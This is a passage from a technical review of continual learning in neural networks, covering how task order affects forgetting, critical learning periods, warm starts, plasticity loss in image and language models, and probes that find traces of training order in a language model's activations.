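The change at 1/γ_sim² is abrupt, a phase transition. It occurs at a load of about 1.4 for two tasks with a similarity of 0.84, and about 3.7 for two with a similarity of 0.52. With 1,000 hidden units, these loads are about 1,400 and 3,700 examples per task. If γ_sim is zero or negative, the network never leaves the failing state once the load exceeds 1. Simulations on altered versions of handwritten digits followed the predicted boundaries. The transition is sharp because the penalty is extreme, so the result applies most directly to methods that hold old weights in place, and less to plain training.

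### Ordering three or more tasks

With more than two tasks, the position of each pair in the sequence also matters. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, studied a linear network whose tasks are random but have chosen degrees of similarity. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden factors that generate them, the average final error, added up over all tasks, is

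error = ‖ C_out^{1/2} ( I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in ) ‖²

C_in is a table of how similar the inputs of each pair of tasks are, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and C_out is the same for the outputs. I is the identity matrix, the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries, and U keeps only the entries of C_in above the diagonal. Rows and columns follow the training order, so the order affects the formula by changing which similarities fall in U.

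If all the tasks have the same output rule, the formula is simple to compute. Every task starts with a remaining error of 1. Training on a task reduces the remaining error of every other task by the trained task's remaining error multiplied by the similarity between the two tasks, and then sets the trained task's own remaining error to 0. The final error is the sum of the squares of the remaining errors.

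For two tasks of similarity ρ, this gives ρ²(1 − ρ)², which is zero when ρ is 0 or 1 and highest when ρ is ½, so intermediate similarity is again the worst. Swapping the tasks makes no difference on average, but it can for a particular pair, as in the example at the start of this section. With three tasks, order matters even on average. Suppose B has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.25 to each other.

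| Training order | Left on A | Left on B | Left on C | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | −0.094 | −0.438 | 0 | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | −0.25 | 0 | −0.063 | 0.066 |

The last order is three times better than the others. Learning A and C has already solved most of B, so the final step is small and disturbs little of what the network learned before.

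Li and Hiratani started with equally similar tasks, changed the similarities slightly, and derived two rules for ordering larger sets of tasks. One is to train the least typical task first and the most typical last, where a task's typicality is its total similarity to the others. In simulations with seven tasks, this beat a random order when the average similarity was high, but not when it was low. The other rule is to make neighbouring tasks as dissimilar as possible. It follows from the theory when the average similarity is positive and there are enough tasks.

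The order A, C, B follows both rules. In a chain of five tasks, where each is most similar to its neighbours, training from one end to the other was among the worst orders. The best order had about one seventh the error of the worst. But choosing the task that gives the lowest error at each step can fail to find the best order. In one set of tasks, the order with the lowest final error had above-average error until about the fourth task.

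*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives exact formulas for linear models with more weights than examples per task. These results qualify the rule about the least typical task. The paper treats two tasks as similar if their best weights are close. If one task differs from the rest, which are identical, its best position in the order depends on what the designer wants to minimise. The table applies the formulas to four tasks, with half as many examples per task as weights, and shows only the part of each quantity that depends on the order, in relative units.

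| Position of the odd task | Forgetting | Final error on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| 2nd | 1.13 | 2.38 |
| 3rd | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| 4th | 3.00 | 3.88 |

The final error is lowest with the odd task first, which agrees with Li and Hiratani, who also measured final error. Forgetting, which counts only what the model loses after learning a task, is lowest with the odd task second. Lin and colleagues proved that the position that minimises forgetting always lies between second and halfway through the sequence, and moves earlier as the model gets larger relative to the data. They also proved that with four or six tasks, half of each of two kinds, alternating between the kinds minimises forgetting. Some terms in their formula are negative, so making two early tasks less similar can reduce forgetting in a longer sequence, even though it increases forgetting when there are only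 two tasks.

### How large the effect is in trained networks

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) trained networks to classify images of striped patterns. They made 21 sets of three tasks and trained on each set in two orders that differed only by a swap of the second and third tasks. The swap changed average forgetting by 0.11 (on a scale where 1 is complete forgetting) and average accuracy by 0.06. In a separate experiment with six tasks, a new random seed alone changed forgetting by only about 0.005, while a new order changed it significantly more. A new seed alone changed accuracy by about 0.05, so the result for forgetting is more reliable.

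Bell and Lawrence tested whether a good task order can be found in advance. They defined a distance between tasks and compared the shortest path through all of them, the longest path and a random one. The longest path caused less forgetting than the shortest, although they had expected the shortest to be best. The gap was 0.056 when they used the true distances between the striped-pattern tasks. They then tried a distance that doesn't require knowing the true ones, the curvature of the old task's loss along the new task's gradient. This curvature combines a Hessian and a gradient, like the terms of the two-step derivation.

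| Data | Tasks | Longest route vs shortest | Longest route vs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns | not stated | 0.065 less forgetting | 0.021 less, not significant |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 0.098 less | 0.053 less, significant |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.105 less | 0.043 less, not significant |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.035 less | 0.026 less, not significant |

The longest route beat the shortest in every test but beat a random order significantly in only one. A random route is often fairly long, and each test used only 10 to 20 sets of tasks, so small gains would be hard to detect. The evidence is therefore stronger that choosing a long route avoids a bad order than that it clearly beats a random one. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives the gap between the longest and shortest routes as 0.011, but its table gives 0.105, which fits the other figures.

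Li and Hiratani's tests were more favourable. They used sets of two-class tasks drawn from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To estimate similarity, they trained a network on each task and measured its error on the others without further training, which requires data from all the tasks beforehand. Both of their ordering rules beat the opposite rule and the average random order, and training the least typical task first worked slightly better than the other rule. Lin and colleagues also found, with handwritten digits, that an odd task was best placed in the first half of the sequence and that alternation caused the least forgetting, though they used only three random seeds.

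The two studies got different results for longer sequences. Bell and Lawrence saw a smaller effect with ten tasks than with five, but the two sets of tasks came from different datasets. Li and Hiratani used only CIFAR-100 and found that the advantage of putting the least typical task first grew from three tasks to seven.

### When similar tasks belong together

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, reached partly opposite advice. They studied a learner that sees each example only once, and derived upper limits on how far its weights drift from the best weights for earlier tasks. When the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, the limit depends on

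q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples per task and γ is the learning rate. If q is below 1, the limit is lower when similar tasks are far apart. If q is above 1, or the loss is convex but may be flat in places, the limit is lower when they are close together. With γμ = 0.001, for instance, q falls below 1 at about 1,390 examples per task.

This threshold is unsuitable as a practical rule because the factor 4 comes from inequalities in the proof and, as Cao and colleagues point out, q is not the rate at which the learner itself converges. An order that lowers the upper limit on forgetting also may not lower the forgetting itself. Because Cao and colleagues' limit always rises as tasks become less similar, it cannot reproduce the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity that Ramasesh and colleagues and Lee and colleagues observed.

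Their experiments are more direct evidence. They trained a small network on six tasks, with one pass through each. Two of the tasks had the same classes (or the same rearrangement of pixels) but different images. They then moved the second of the pair further from the first in the training order.

| Position of the second similar task | Accuracy, rearranged digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
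| Next to the first | 75.4% | 23.6% |
| Three places later | 74.2% | 23.2% |
| Five places later | 73.6% | 21.7% |

Keeping the pair together was better on both datasets, but only by about two points between the extremes.

The amount of training on each task probably explains much of the disagreement. In Li and Hiratani's model, training continues until the task is solved, so repeating it immediately achieves nothing. For three tasks A, B and C with similarities of 0.3, and a second copy of A, the calculation above gives a final error of 0.277 for the order A, A, B, C and 0.013 for A, B, C, A, where the second copy repairs the damage done by B and C. A learner that sees each example once has not fully learned A, so it learns more from an immediate second copy. Cao and colleagues also found that accuracy on the rearranged digits fell from 72.5% to 57.9% when they raised the number of examples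 per task from 1,500 to 5,000. Longer training on each task also did more damage to the others in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits.

| Study | Training on each task | What it measures | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hiratani | Until solved | Final error on all tasks | Least typical first, dissimilar neighbours |
| Lin and colleagues | Until solved | Forgetting | Odd task early but not first, alternate kinds |
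| Bell and Lawrence | 1,000 to 3,000 passes | Forgetting | Longest route through the tasks |
| Cao and colleagues | One pass | A limit on forgetting, and accuracy | Similar tasks together, unless q is below 1 |

A designer who can train fully on each task should therefore spread similar tasks out and put an unusual one early. The unusual task should come first if final accuracy matters most, and a little later if the aim is to preserve what the network has already learned. With a single short pass, keeping similar tasks together is safer, though the expected gain is small. An experiment could test whether the best order depends on the amount of training by using the same tasks in the same orders, once with a single pass and once with training until each task is solved.

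## What the earliest data fixes

In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data damages a network's old skills. Early data can also limit what the network learns from all later data.

### A blurred start

If surgeons remove a cataract from a child's eye too late, the eye may never see normally, even though light now reaches it. Biologists use the term critical period for the early window in which such a deficit does permanent harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for critical periods in image classifiers. To imitate a cataract, they shrank the 32×32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 to 8×8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained convolutional networks on these blurred images for different numbers of epochs and then on the sharp originals for 160 more, so every network had the same amount of clean training.

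Networks trained first on blurred images recovered if they switched to sharp images early. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made clearly more errors, up to three times as many as one trained only on sharp images. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. Sensitivity to blur peaked at around epoch 30, when the accuracy of a network trained without blur was still rising fast. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

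Turning every photograph upside down for the early epochs did no lasting harm, and neither did shuffling the labels so that, say, every cat counted as a truck. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures at every scale, so the detectors that the network builds for them remain useful. The network can correct for shuffled labels by changing its last layer. Blur, however, removes the small-scale structure that the lower and middle layers would have learned to detect. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, although noise carries no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on noise learns nothing about images, while one trained on blurred images learns that they have no fine detail.

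The effect also appeared in a residual network (a design with shortcuts between layers), in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and with the Adam optimizer. It was stronger in deeper networks.

### Information in the weights

To find out what closes the window, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

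tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p_w(y|x)‖²

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to label y for image x. The average is over the images, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A high value means that small changes in the weights change the predictions a lot.

The trace rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving, and sensitivity to blur closely followed it. Blur also changed which layers held the information. A network trained on sharp images relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its top layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the switch to sharp images. If the switch came earlier, some of the information could still move back to the middle layers. Flipped images did not change the distribution across layers, which fits with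 flipping being harmless.

The layer measurements help to explain the damage, but the fall in total Fisher information is harder to interpret. It can happen simply because the model has become confident. Suppose a model has one weight w and calls an image a cat with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Achille and colleagues read the fall as the network discarding redundant information, and suggest that it has passed through a narrow, steeply curved part of the loss surface into a wide valley that it cannot leave. Their evidence is a correlation, since they did not change the Fisher information directly to see what happened to the window.

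### Competing pathways in linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks that have neither dying units nor vanishing gradients, so critical periods don't require either problem. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. Its output is a linear function of the input, but its learning is nonlinear because each matrix's gradient depends on the others.

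Their first network has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Blocking a pathway stops its weights from changing. Let s be the full strength of a feature that the network has to learn, and a and b the parts that pathways A and B contribute. If the D layers of each pathway start with equal, small strengths, the equations reduce to

growth rate of a = D · a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − a − b)

and the same for b with the letters swapped. The last bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. With one layer, the power of a is zero and both pathways grow equally fast. With more layers, the stronger pathway grows faster, so a head start becomes an advantage that lasts.

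Take a feature of strength 10, with both pathways starting at 0.01, and block B until A reaches 1. The equation then gives these results at the end of training:

| Layers in each pathway | Learned by A | Learned by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Once A and B have learned the whole feature, the bracket is zero and blocking B changes nothing. The window therefore closes when nothing is left to learn, without any change in the learning rule. The network learns strong features first, so blocking B midway through training affects only the weaker ones. Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a classic animal experiment by disabling one feature in pathway A while B was blocked. When they unblocked B, it learned only that feature.

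In this model the two pathways together always end up with the right answer, and only how much each contributes changes. To study lasting errors, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, in which a network learns from some entries of a table and predicts the rest, as a film service does with ratings. Each table was 100 by 100, and the network trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. The tables' rank, the number of independent patterns that generate them, was 10 in the first task and 5 in the second.

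Long training on the first task made two- and three-layer networks worse at filling in the second table, especially the three-layer ones. A one-layer network showed no effect, but only because it can never learn anything about entries it has not seen. The patterns left over from the first task let the deeper networks fit the visible entries without finding the simpler five-pattern solution. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm. Starting with a rank-10 table also did no harm when the network saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries, because that many entries ruled out the wrong solutions. In these experiments, early training did permanent harm only when there was too little later data to correct it.

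### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with the residual network and confirmed the loss. The learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% every epoch. After 140 blurred epochs it was about 0.0014, so the network could take only tiny steps when it began training on sharp images. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch, the gap nearly closed.

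Achille and colleagues had rejected this explanation because a critical period also appeared when they kept the learning rate constant. But that rate was 0.001, which is also small. Pawlak found that the larger the restarted rate, the better the final network. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs made the result worse, because it lowered the rate from about 0.054 or 0.030. The damage can therefore occur without a falling learning rate, but a low rate seems to prevent recovery.

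In biology, "critical" means that later experience cannot undo the harm. That is too strong for most of the damage that blur does to these classifiers, so "sensitive period" would fit better. The early epochs matter more than later ones under a given training schedule, but a different schedule can recover most of the loss.

Some damage may be harder to repair. When Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes, the trained networks often confused those classes with the clean ones, and restarting the learning rate helped less. Overall accuracy could remain high, so this damage is easy to miss. Pawlak tested only one network design on one dataset.

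### Warm starts

Training first on only part of a clean dataset can do the same kind of harm. A company that receives new data every day might continue training yesterday's network, which is called a warm start, instead of starting again from random weights. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they had fitted it, then on all of it, and compared them with fresh networks trained on all the data from the beginning. The table gives accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, with the fresh network first and the warm-started one second. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

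| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 78.0% / 74.4% | 41.4% / 35.0% | 93.6% / 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% / 36.1% | 11.6% / 9.9% | 76.7% / 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% / 33.3% | 10.2% / 9.9% | 22.4% / 22.2% |

The residual networks fitted the training images equally well whether they were warm-started or trained from scratch, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images. Warm-starting barely hurt logistic regression, which is a convex problem. Both halves of the data came from the same distribution, so a change in the data cannot explain the gap. The warm-started network also trained longer on the first half, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order, but a few epochs on that half were enough to hurt performance on new images. When the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, the gap grew with each batch.

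Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with the warm start, so the further training had in effect erased the first round. Pawlak's repair also worked for warm starts and closed the gap completely, but every network in those tests had 160 epochs on the full dataset, as many as a network trained from scratch. These tests therefore show that a network can recover from a bad start, but not that the start saved any training.

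A network that has already fitted the old images gets small gradients from them and much larger ones from the new images, and this imbalance may be the cause. Ash and Adams' remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round. In a simple network without bias terms, shrinking the weights of L layers multiplies the output scores by λ^L. With λ = 0.6 and three layers, scores of 5 and 0 for two classes become 1.08 and 0. The network still picks the same class, but its confidence drops from 99% to 75%, so the old images produce sizeable gradients again.

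With λ = 0.6, a residual network matched the accuracy of fresh training and trained much faster. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not close the accuracy gap. Warm starts help when the second dataset is small, which is why pretraining on a large dataset is so common. But Ash and Adams found that this advantage often disappears as the second dataset grows, at a point that is hard to predict.

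### After thousands of tasks

Some networks cope with the first few changes of task and fail only after many. *AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as the state in which further training improves a network less effectively than it would improve a new one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the largest demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They made a long sequence of two-class tasks by pairing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task might be telling cats from houses, and the next telling stop signs from school buses. The network made 250 passes through each task's 1,200 training images. All the tasks were about equally hard, so falling accuracy on new tasks would mean the network was learning less well.

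On early tasks the network got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, at every learning rate tested, it did about as well as a linear model or worse. The output weights were reset at each task boundary, which helped the networks but would not happen in a real stream. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on up to 800 versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels rearranged differently, without signaling when the version changed. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then steadily fell.

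A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Its environment never changed, but its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

Inside the failing networks, many units had become dormant, meaning that they were almost never active, and the remaining units had become more alike. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. At every step it updates a usefulness score for each unit:

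new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |activation| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement does not disturb the network's outputs. A new unit starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. Replacement is rare, and in one 512-unit layer it happened about once every 200 updates.

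A second experiment trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and keeping the data from all earlier classes so that forgetting did not affect the comparison. At first, this network was more accurate than one retrained from scratch. The advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Continual backpropagation removed all of this loss and reached 76.1% accuracy, while shrink and perturb, applied at every step, removed only part of it. On the ImageNet tasks, both methods maintained plasticity, as did a penalty on large weights, and continual backpropagation performed best.

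### One cause or several

Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and normalisation (rescaling activations) made plasticity loss worse. But in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that normalising each layer was highly effective when combined with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. They argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, and that treating only one is not always enough. If so, a method that fails alone can still work well when combined with others.

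Other work has identified a possible cause of plasticity loss and further remedies. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface becomes flat in most directions at the starting point, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that resetting individual weights works in more kinds of settings than resetting whole units. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity* (2025) reports that plasticity loss disappears in regression, classification and policy evaluation when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes stored past examples, with no resets or changes to backpropagation.

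### Language models

Most of these experiments trained small networks on images. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting the table that represents the vocabulary), on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each language before the next. After every cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve, which is larger when the loss falls more slowly or stays higher.

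At first, training on other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-weight model. The fitted rule is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches before the decline begins. Doubling the size of the model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For one billion weights the rule gives 360 stretches, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion it gives about 9 trillion. These are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested, and the fit is rough even within the tested range.

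The decline is also measured against the model's own result after the first cycle, so a copy can count as having lost plasticity while still learning Vietnamese faster than a model that starts from random weights.

The decline also appeared without abrupt changes of language, in the three models that trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. In the 27-million-weight model, the result became worse than its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion tokens of the cycle. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) likewise found the problem less serious when tasks change gradually. Sudden changes seem to speed up the decline without being its only cause.

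Dormant units don't fully explain the loss of plasticity either. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though the share of dormant units did not rise. Weight size and the behaviour of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use, were also imperfect indicators of the loss.

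### Worse, slower or repairable

A network can end up worse without learning more slowly, and it can learn more slowly without ending up worse. Ash and Adams' warm-started networks learned faster than fresh ones but ended up less accurate on new images. The Vietnamese test combines speed and final loss in one number and stops after a fixed amount of training, so it cannot show whether an older model would eventually catch up. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes two types of plasticity loss: one in which the network's representations collapse and it cannot learn the new data, and another in which it fits the training data well but does worse on test data.

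Raising the learning rate again repaired almost all the damage that a single bad start did to Pawlak's classifiers, but changing optimizer settings did not protect networks through long streams of data. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, Dohare and colleagues reset the learning rate to 0.1 whenever new classes arrived, and the network still fell behind a retrained one. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge cleared the optimizer's stored averages and restarted the learning-rate schedule at each change of language, but plasticity still declined.

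One reason is easy to see in networks whose units output zero for any negative input. If such a unit outputs zero on every example, its gradient is also zero, so a larger learning rate doesn't change its weights. Resetting the unit gives it new incoming weights, so it may respond to some examples again.

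## What training order leaves inside a network

Training on a long stream of data leaves dormant units in a network. The order of the data also affects how the network represents its tasks and whether an old fact is still in the weights after the network stops giving the right answer, neither of which test scores alone can show.

### People and networks on the same two tasks

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults played a gardening game. On each trial they saw a garden and a tree, and decided whether to plant the tree. In one garden a tree's growth depended only on how leafy it was, and in the other only on how branchy it was. Players had to work out these rules from the rewards alone. Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden, followed by 200 test trials with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random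 order.

Four groups differed only in the order of their training trials. The first spent 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other. The second changed gardens every 20 trials, the third changed every 2 trials, and the fourth saw the gardens in random order. The first group did best at test, beating the random-order group by about half a standard deviation. It even did better on test trials where the garden had just changed, although it had practised only one change.

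The players' errors suggest why. People who trained on interleaved gardens were more likely to settle on one compromise rule for both, mixing leafiness with branchiness, while those who trained in long blocks more often learned a separate rule for each garden.

Flesch and colleagues then rotated the rules by 45 degrees, so that growth depended on a mixture of the two features that is hard to put into words. The four groups scored about the same. Players who trained in long blocks still learned more accurate rules, but they also made more random errors, which cancelled the benefit. In a further experiment with the original rules, players arranged the trees by similarity before training. Those who sorted them by leafiness and branchiness gained the most from long blocks.

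According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people tend to learn better from blocked training when a short rule governs the task, and from interleaved training when there is no such rule.

Convolutional networks trained on the same trees and gardens gave the opposite result. They quickly reached top accuracy on both tasks with interleaved training, but with blocked training their accuracy fell to chance after each switch. Flesch and colleagues also found that in the layers near the input, images with similar pixels produced similar activations. In the deeper layers, the pattern of similarities changed with each switch to match the categories of the most recent task. This fits Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that forgetting comes mostly from the deeper layers.

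Prior knowledge helped the networks, as it had helped the players. Flesch and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress each tree image into two numbers and rebuild the image from them, with no gardens or rewards. The two numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. When this network supplied the input for the gardening tasks, blocked training still caused forgetting, but less of it.

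### Rich and lazy learning

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), Flesch, Juechems and colleagues examined how a network can keep two such tasks apart. They replaced the trees with images of a blurry blob. The network had to classify each blob by its horizontal position in task A and by its vertical position in task B, and an extra input gave the task label. The network had one hidden layer, and they varied the scale of its random starting weights.

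- **Lazy learning** occurs when the starting weights are large. The hidden layer hardly changes and acts as a fixed random recoding of the input, so most of the learning takes place in the output weights.
- **Rich learning** occurs when the starting weights are small. The hidden weights have to grow, and they grow in directions that reduce the loss, so the hidden units come to represent the features that the tasks need.

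Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, while rich networks handled noisy images better. Rich networks also needed fewer dimensions, with six directions accounting for 95% of the variation in a rich network's hidden activations, compared with nine in a lazy network. Three of the six were enough for full accuracy in the rich network, compared with eight of the nine in the lazy one.

The lazy network's hidden layer kept a full grid of horizontal and vertical positions for both tasks. In the rich network, activations varied almost only with horizontal position in task A and almost only with vertical position in task B. The directions in which activations varied in the two tasks were therefore orthogonal (at right angles), so a change along one does not affect the other, as with the 90° inputs in the linear model.

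Rich networks achieved this separation by gating, or using the task label to switch hidden units on and off. Each unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a blob's position contributes between −1 and 1 to a unit, and the task label contributes +1 in task A and −1 in task B. In task A the total lies between 0 and 2, so the unit's output varies with the blob's position. In task B the total is never above 0, so the unit outputs zero for every image. In the rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one task. Removing these units cut accuracy to about 70%, while removing the units that responded in both tasks did not reduce accuracy.

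Brain scans of people who had learned the tree game showed a similar arrangement in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, as did recordings from one of two monkeys doing a comparable task. But this study trained all its networks on interleaved tasks, so it shows the effect of the starting weights, not the effect of training order.

### One network, two orders

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained the same kind of network on the blob tasks, always with small starting weights, and varied only the training order.

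| | Interleaved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% on both tasks | Learned the second task, lost the first |
| Rule applied to task 1 | Its own | That of task 2 |
| Representations of the two tasks | Orthogonal | Parallel |
| Hidden units that respond only to one task's relevant feature | About 20% | None |

So the order of the same data determined whether the network built separate representations or reused one for both tasks, even though every image came with a task label in both conditions. During a block, the label never changed and the network could solve each task without it, so the network never developed gating. A task label helps little if the order of the data lets the network solve each task without it.

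Flesch, Nagy and colleagues then made two changes that brought the network closer to human behaviour. First, they made the task signal sluggish, so that each trial's signal included some of the signal from earlier trials. This blurs the signal when tasks switch at random, but not when they come in long blocks. Second, after each gradient update, they strengthened the connections between the task signal and the hidden units carrying the relevant feature, which lets gating develop even in blocked training. With both changes, the network learned the two tasks in sequence without forgetting, and did worse when they were interleaved.

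A different network in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also benefited from blocking. It was trained in the same orders as the players in the 2018 study, and it scored 82.2% after blocked training and 79.3% after interleaved training, compared with 91.8% and 87.6% for people. The harm blocked training does to ordinary networks therefore depends partly on how they learn.

### A trace of training order

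The two gardening tasks conflict because they require different answers for the same tree. Training order also affects a network when the datasets don't conflict. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after another and found that its activations reflected the order.

The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when a person was born or what they did. The researchers replaced each name with a made-up alias, so the model could not use what it already knew about the person. Each alias appeared in only one of the six datasets, and the model made five passes through each dataset before moving on to the next.

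They then asked the model a type of question it had not trained on, such as what a given alias meant. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, in layer 13 of 16, and averaged them over the aliases in each of the six datasets. This gave six average activation patterns, c₁ to c₆. The difference c₁ − c₆ defines a direction in activation space, and each average's position along that direction is a single number.

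The six averages lay along this direction in the order of training, and roughly on a straight line. The first and last averages are bound to lie apart, because they define the direction, but the calculation doesn't force the other four into order. When the researchers averaged the direction over two training runs, it also put the averages from two other runs, which used different aliases, in the right order. Even the direction from c₅ to c₆ ordered all six datasets correctly, though directions between neighbouring early datasets, such as c₁ and c₂, put a few in the wrong place.

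The trace is faint, since the plane that best fits the six averages contains only about 1% of the total variation in the activations, and the activations for different datasets overlap heavily. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, could still tell aliases in the first dataset from aliases in the last more than 90% of the time. The probes were tested on aliases not used to train them, so they could not have memorised which alias belonged where. Neighbouring datasets were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

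In a version with two datasets, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model could also be trained to report which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on aliases left out of that extra training, against 50% for guessing. This does not show that the model uses the information when it answers ordinary questions.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Three checks support the view that training order caused the effect. Probes did no better than guessing when the model trained on all the data mixed from the start, when it had no training on the aliases, or when the researchers shuffled the probes' training labels.

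The trace appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights and in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, where probes scored about 85%. The Llama model was trained with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The trace didn't depend on repeated examples either, since a single pass through a larger set of distinct examples gave the same probe accuracy as five passes through the smaller set.

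A probe might detect only that a model is more confident about recent data, or that recent data produce larger activations. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured six statistics of the activations, including their size and spread, and seven of the model's output scores, including how uncertain the next word was. They then removed examples until the two datasets matched on every statistic in a group, and trained new probes on the rest. Compared with removing the same number of examples at random, matching lowered accuracy further at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on uncertainty over longer stretches of generated text lowered accuracy by several points at most positions. Confidence may therefore contribute to the trace, but these measures do not account for most of it.

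### What the direction might encode

Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed the training in several ways to find out what the direction measures.

| Training | Position along the direction |
|---|---|
| Datasets not yet used for training | At the opposite end from the most recent data |
| One earlier dataset used again as a seventh stage | That dataset moves to the most recent end |
| 15 passes through one dataset instead of 5 | That dataset moves further towards the recent end |
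| 30 further passes through all six datasets mixed together | The original order remains, with smaller gaps |

The seventh stage shows that the direction does not record when the model was first trained on each dataset, because training on a dataset again moved it along the direction without changing when it first appeared. How recently the model was trained on each dataset fits the results better. But repeating an earlier dataset sometimes also moved the datasets that had followed it and reversed their order, which would not happen if the direction simply recorded when each dataset was last used.

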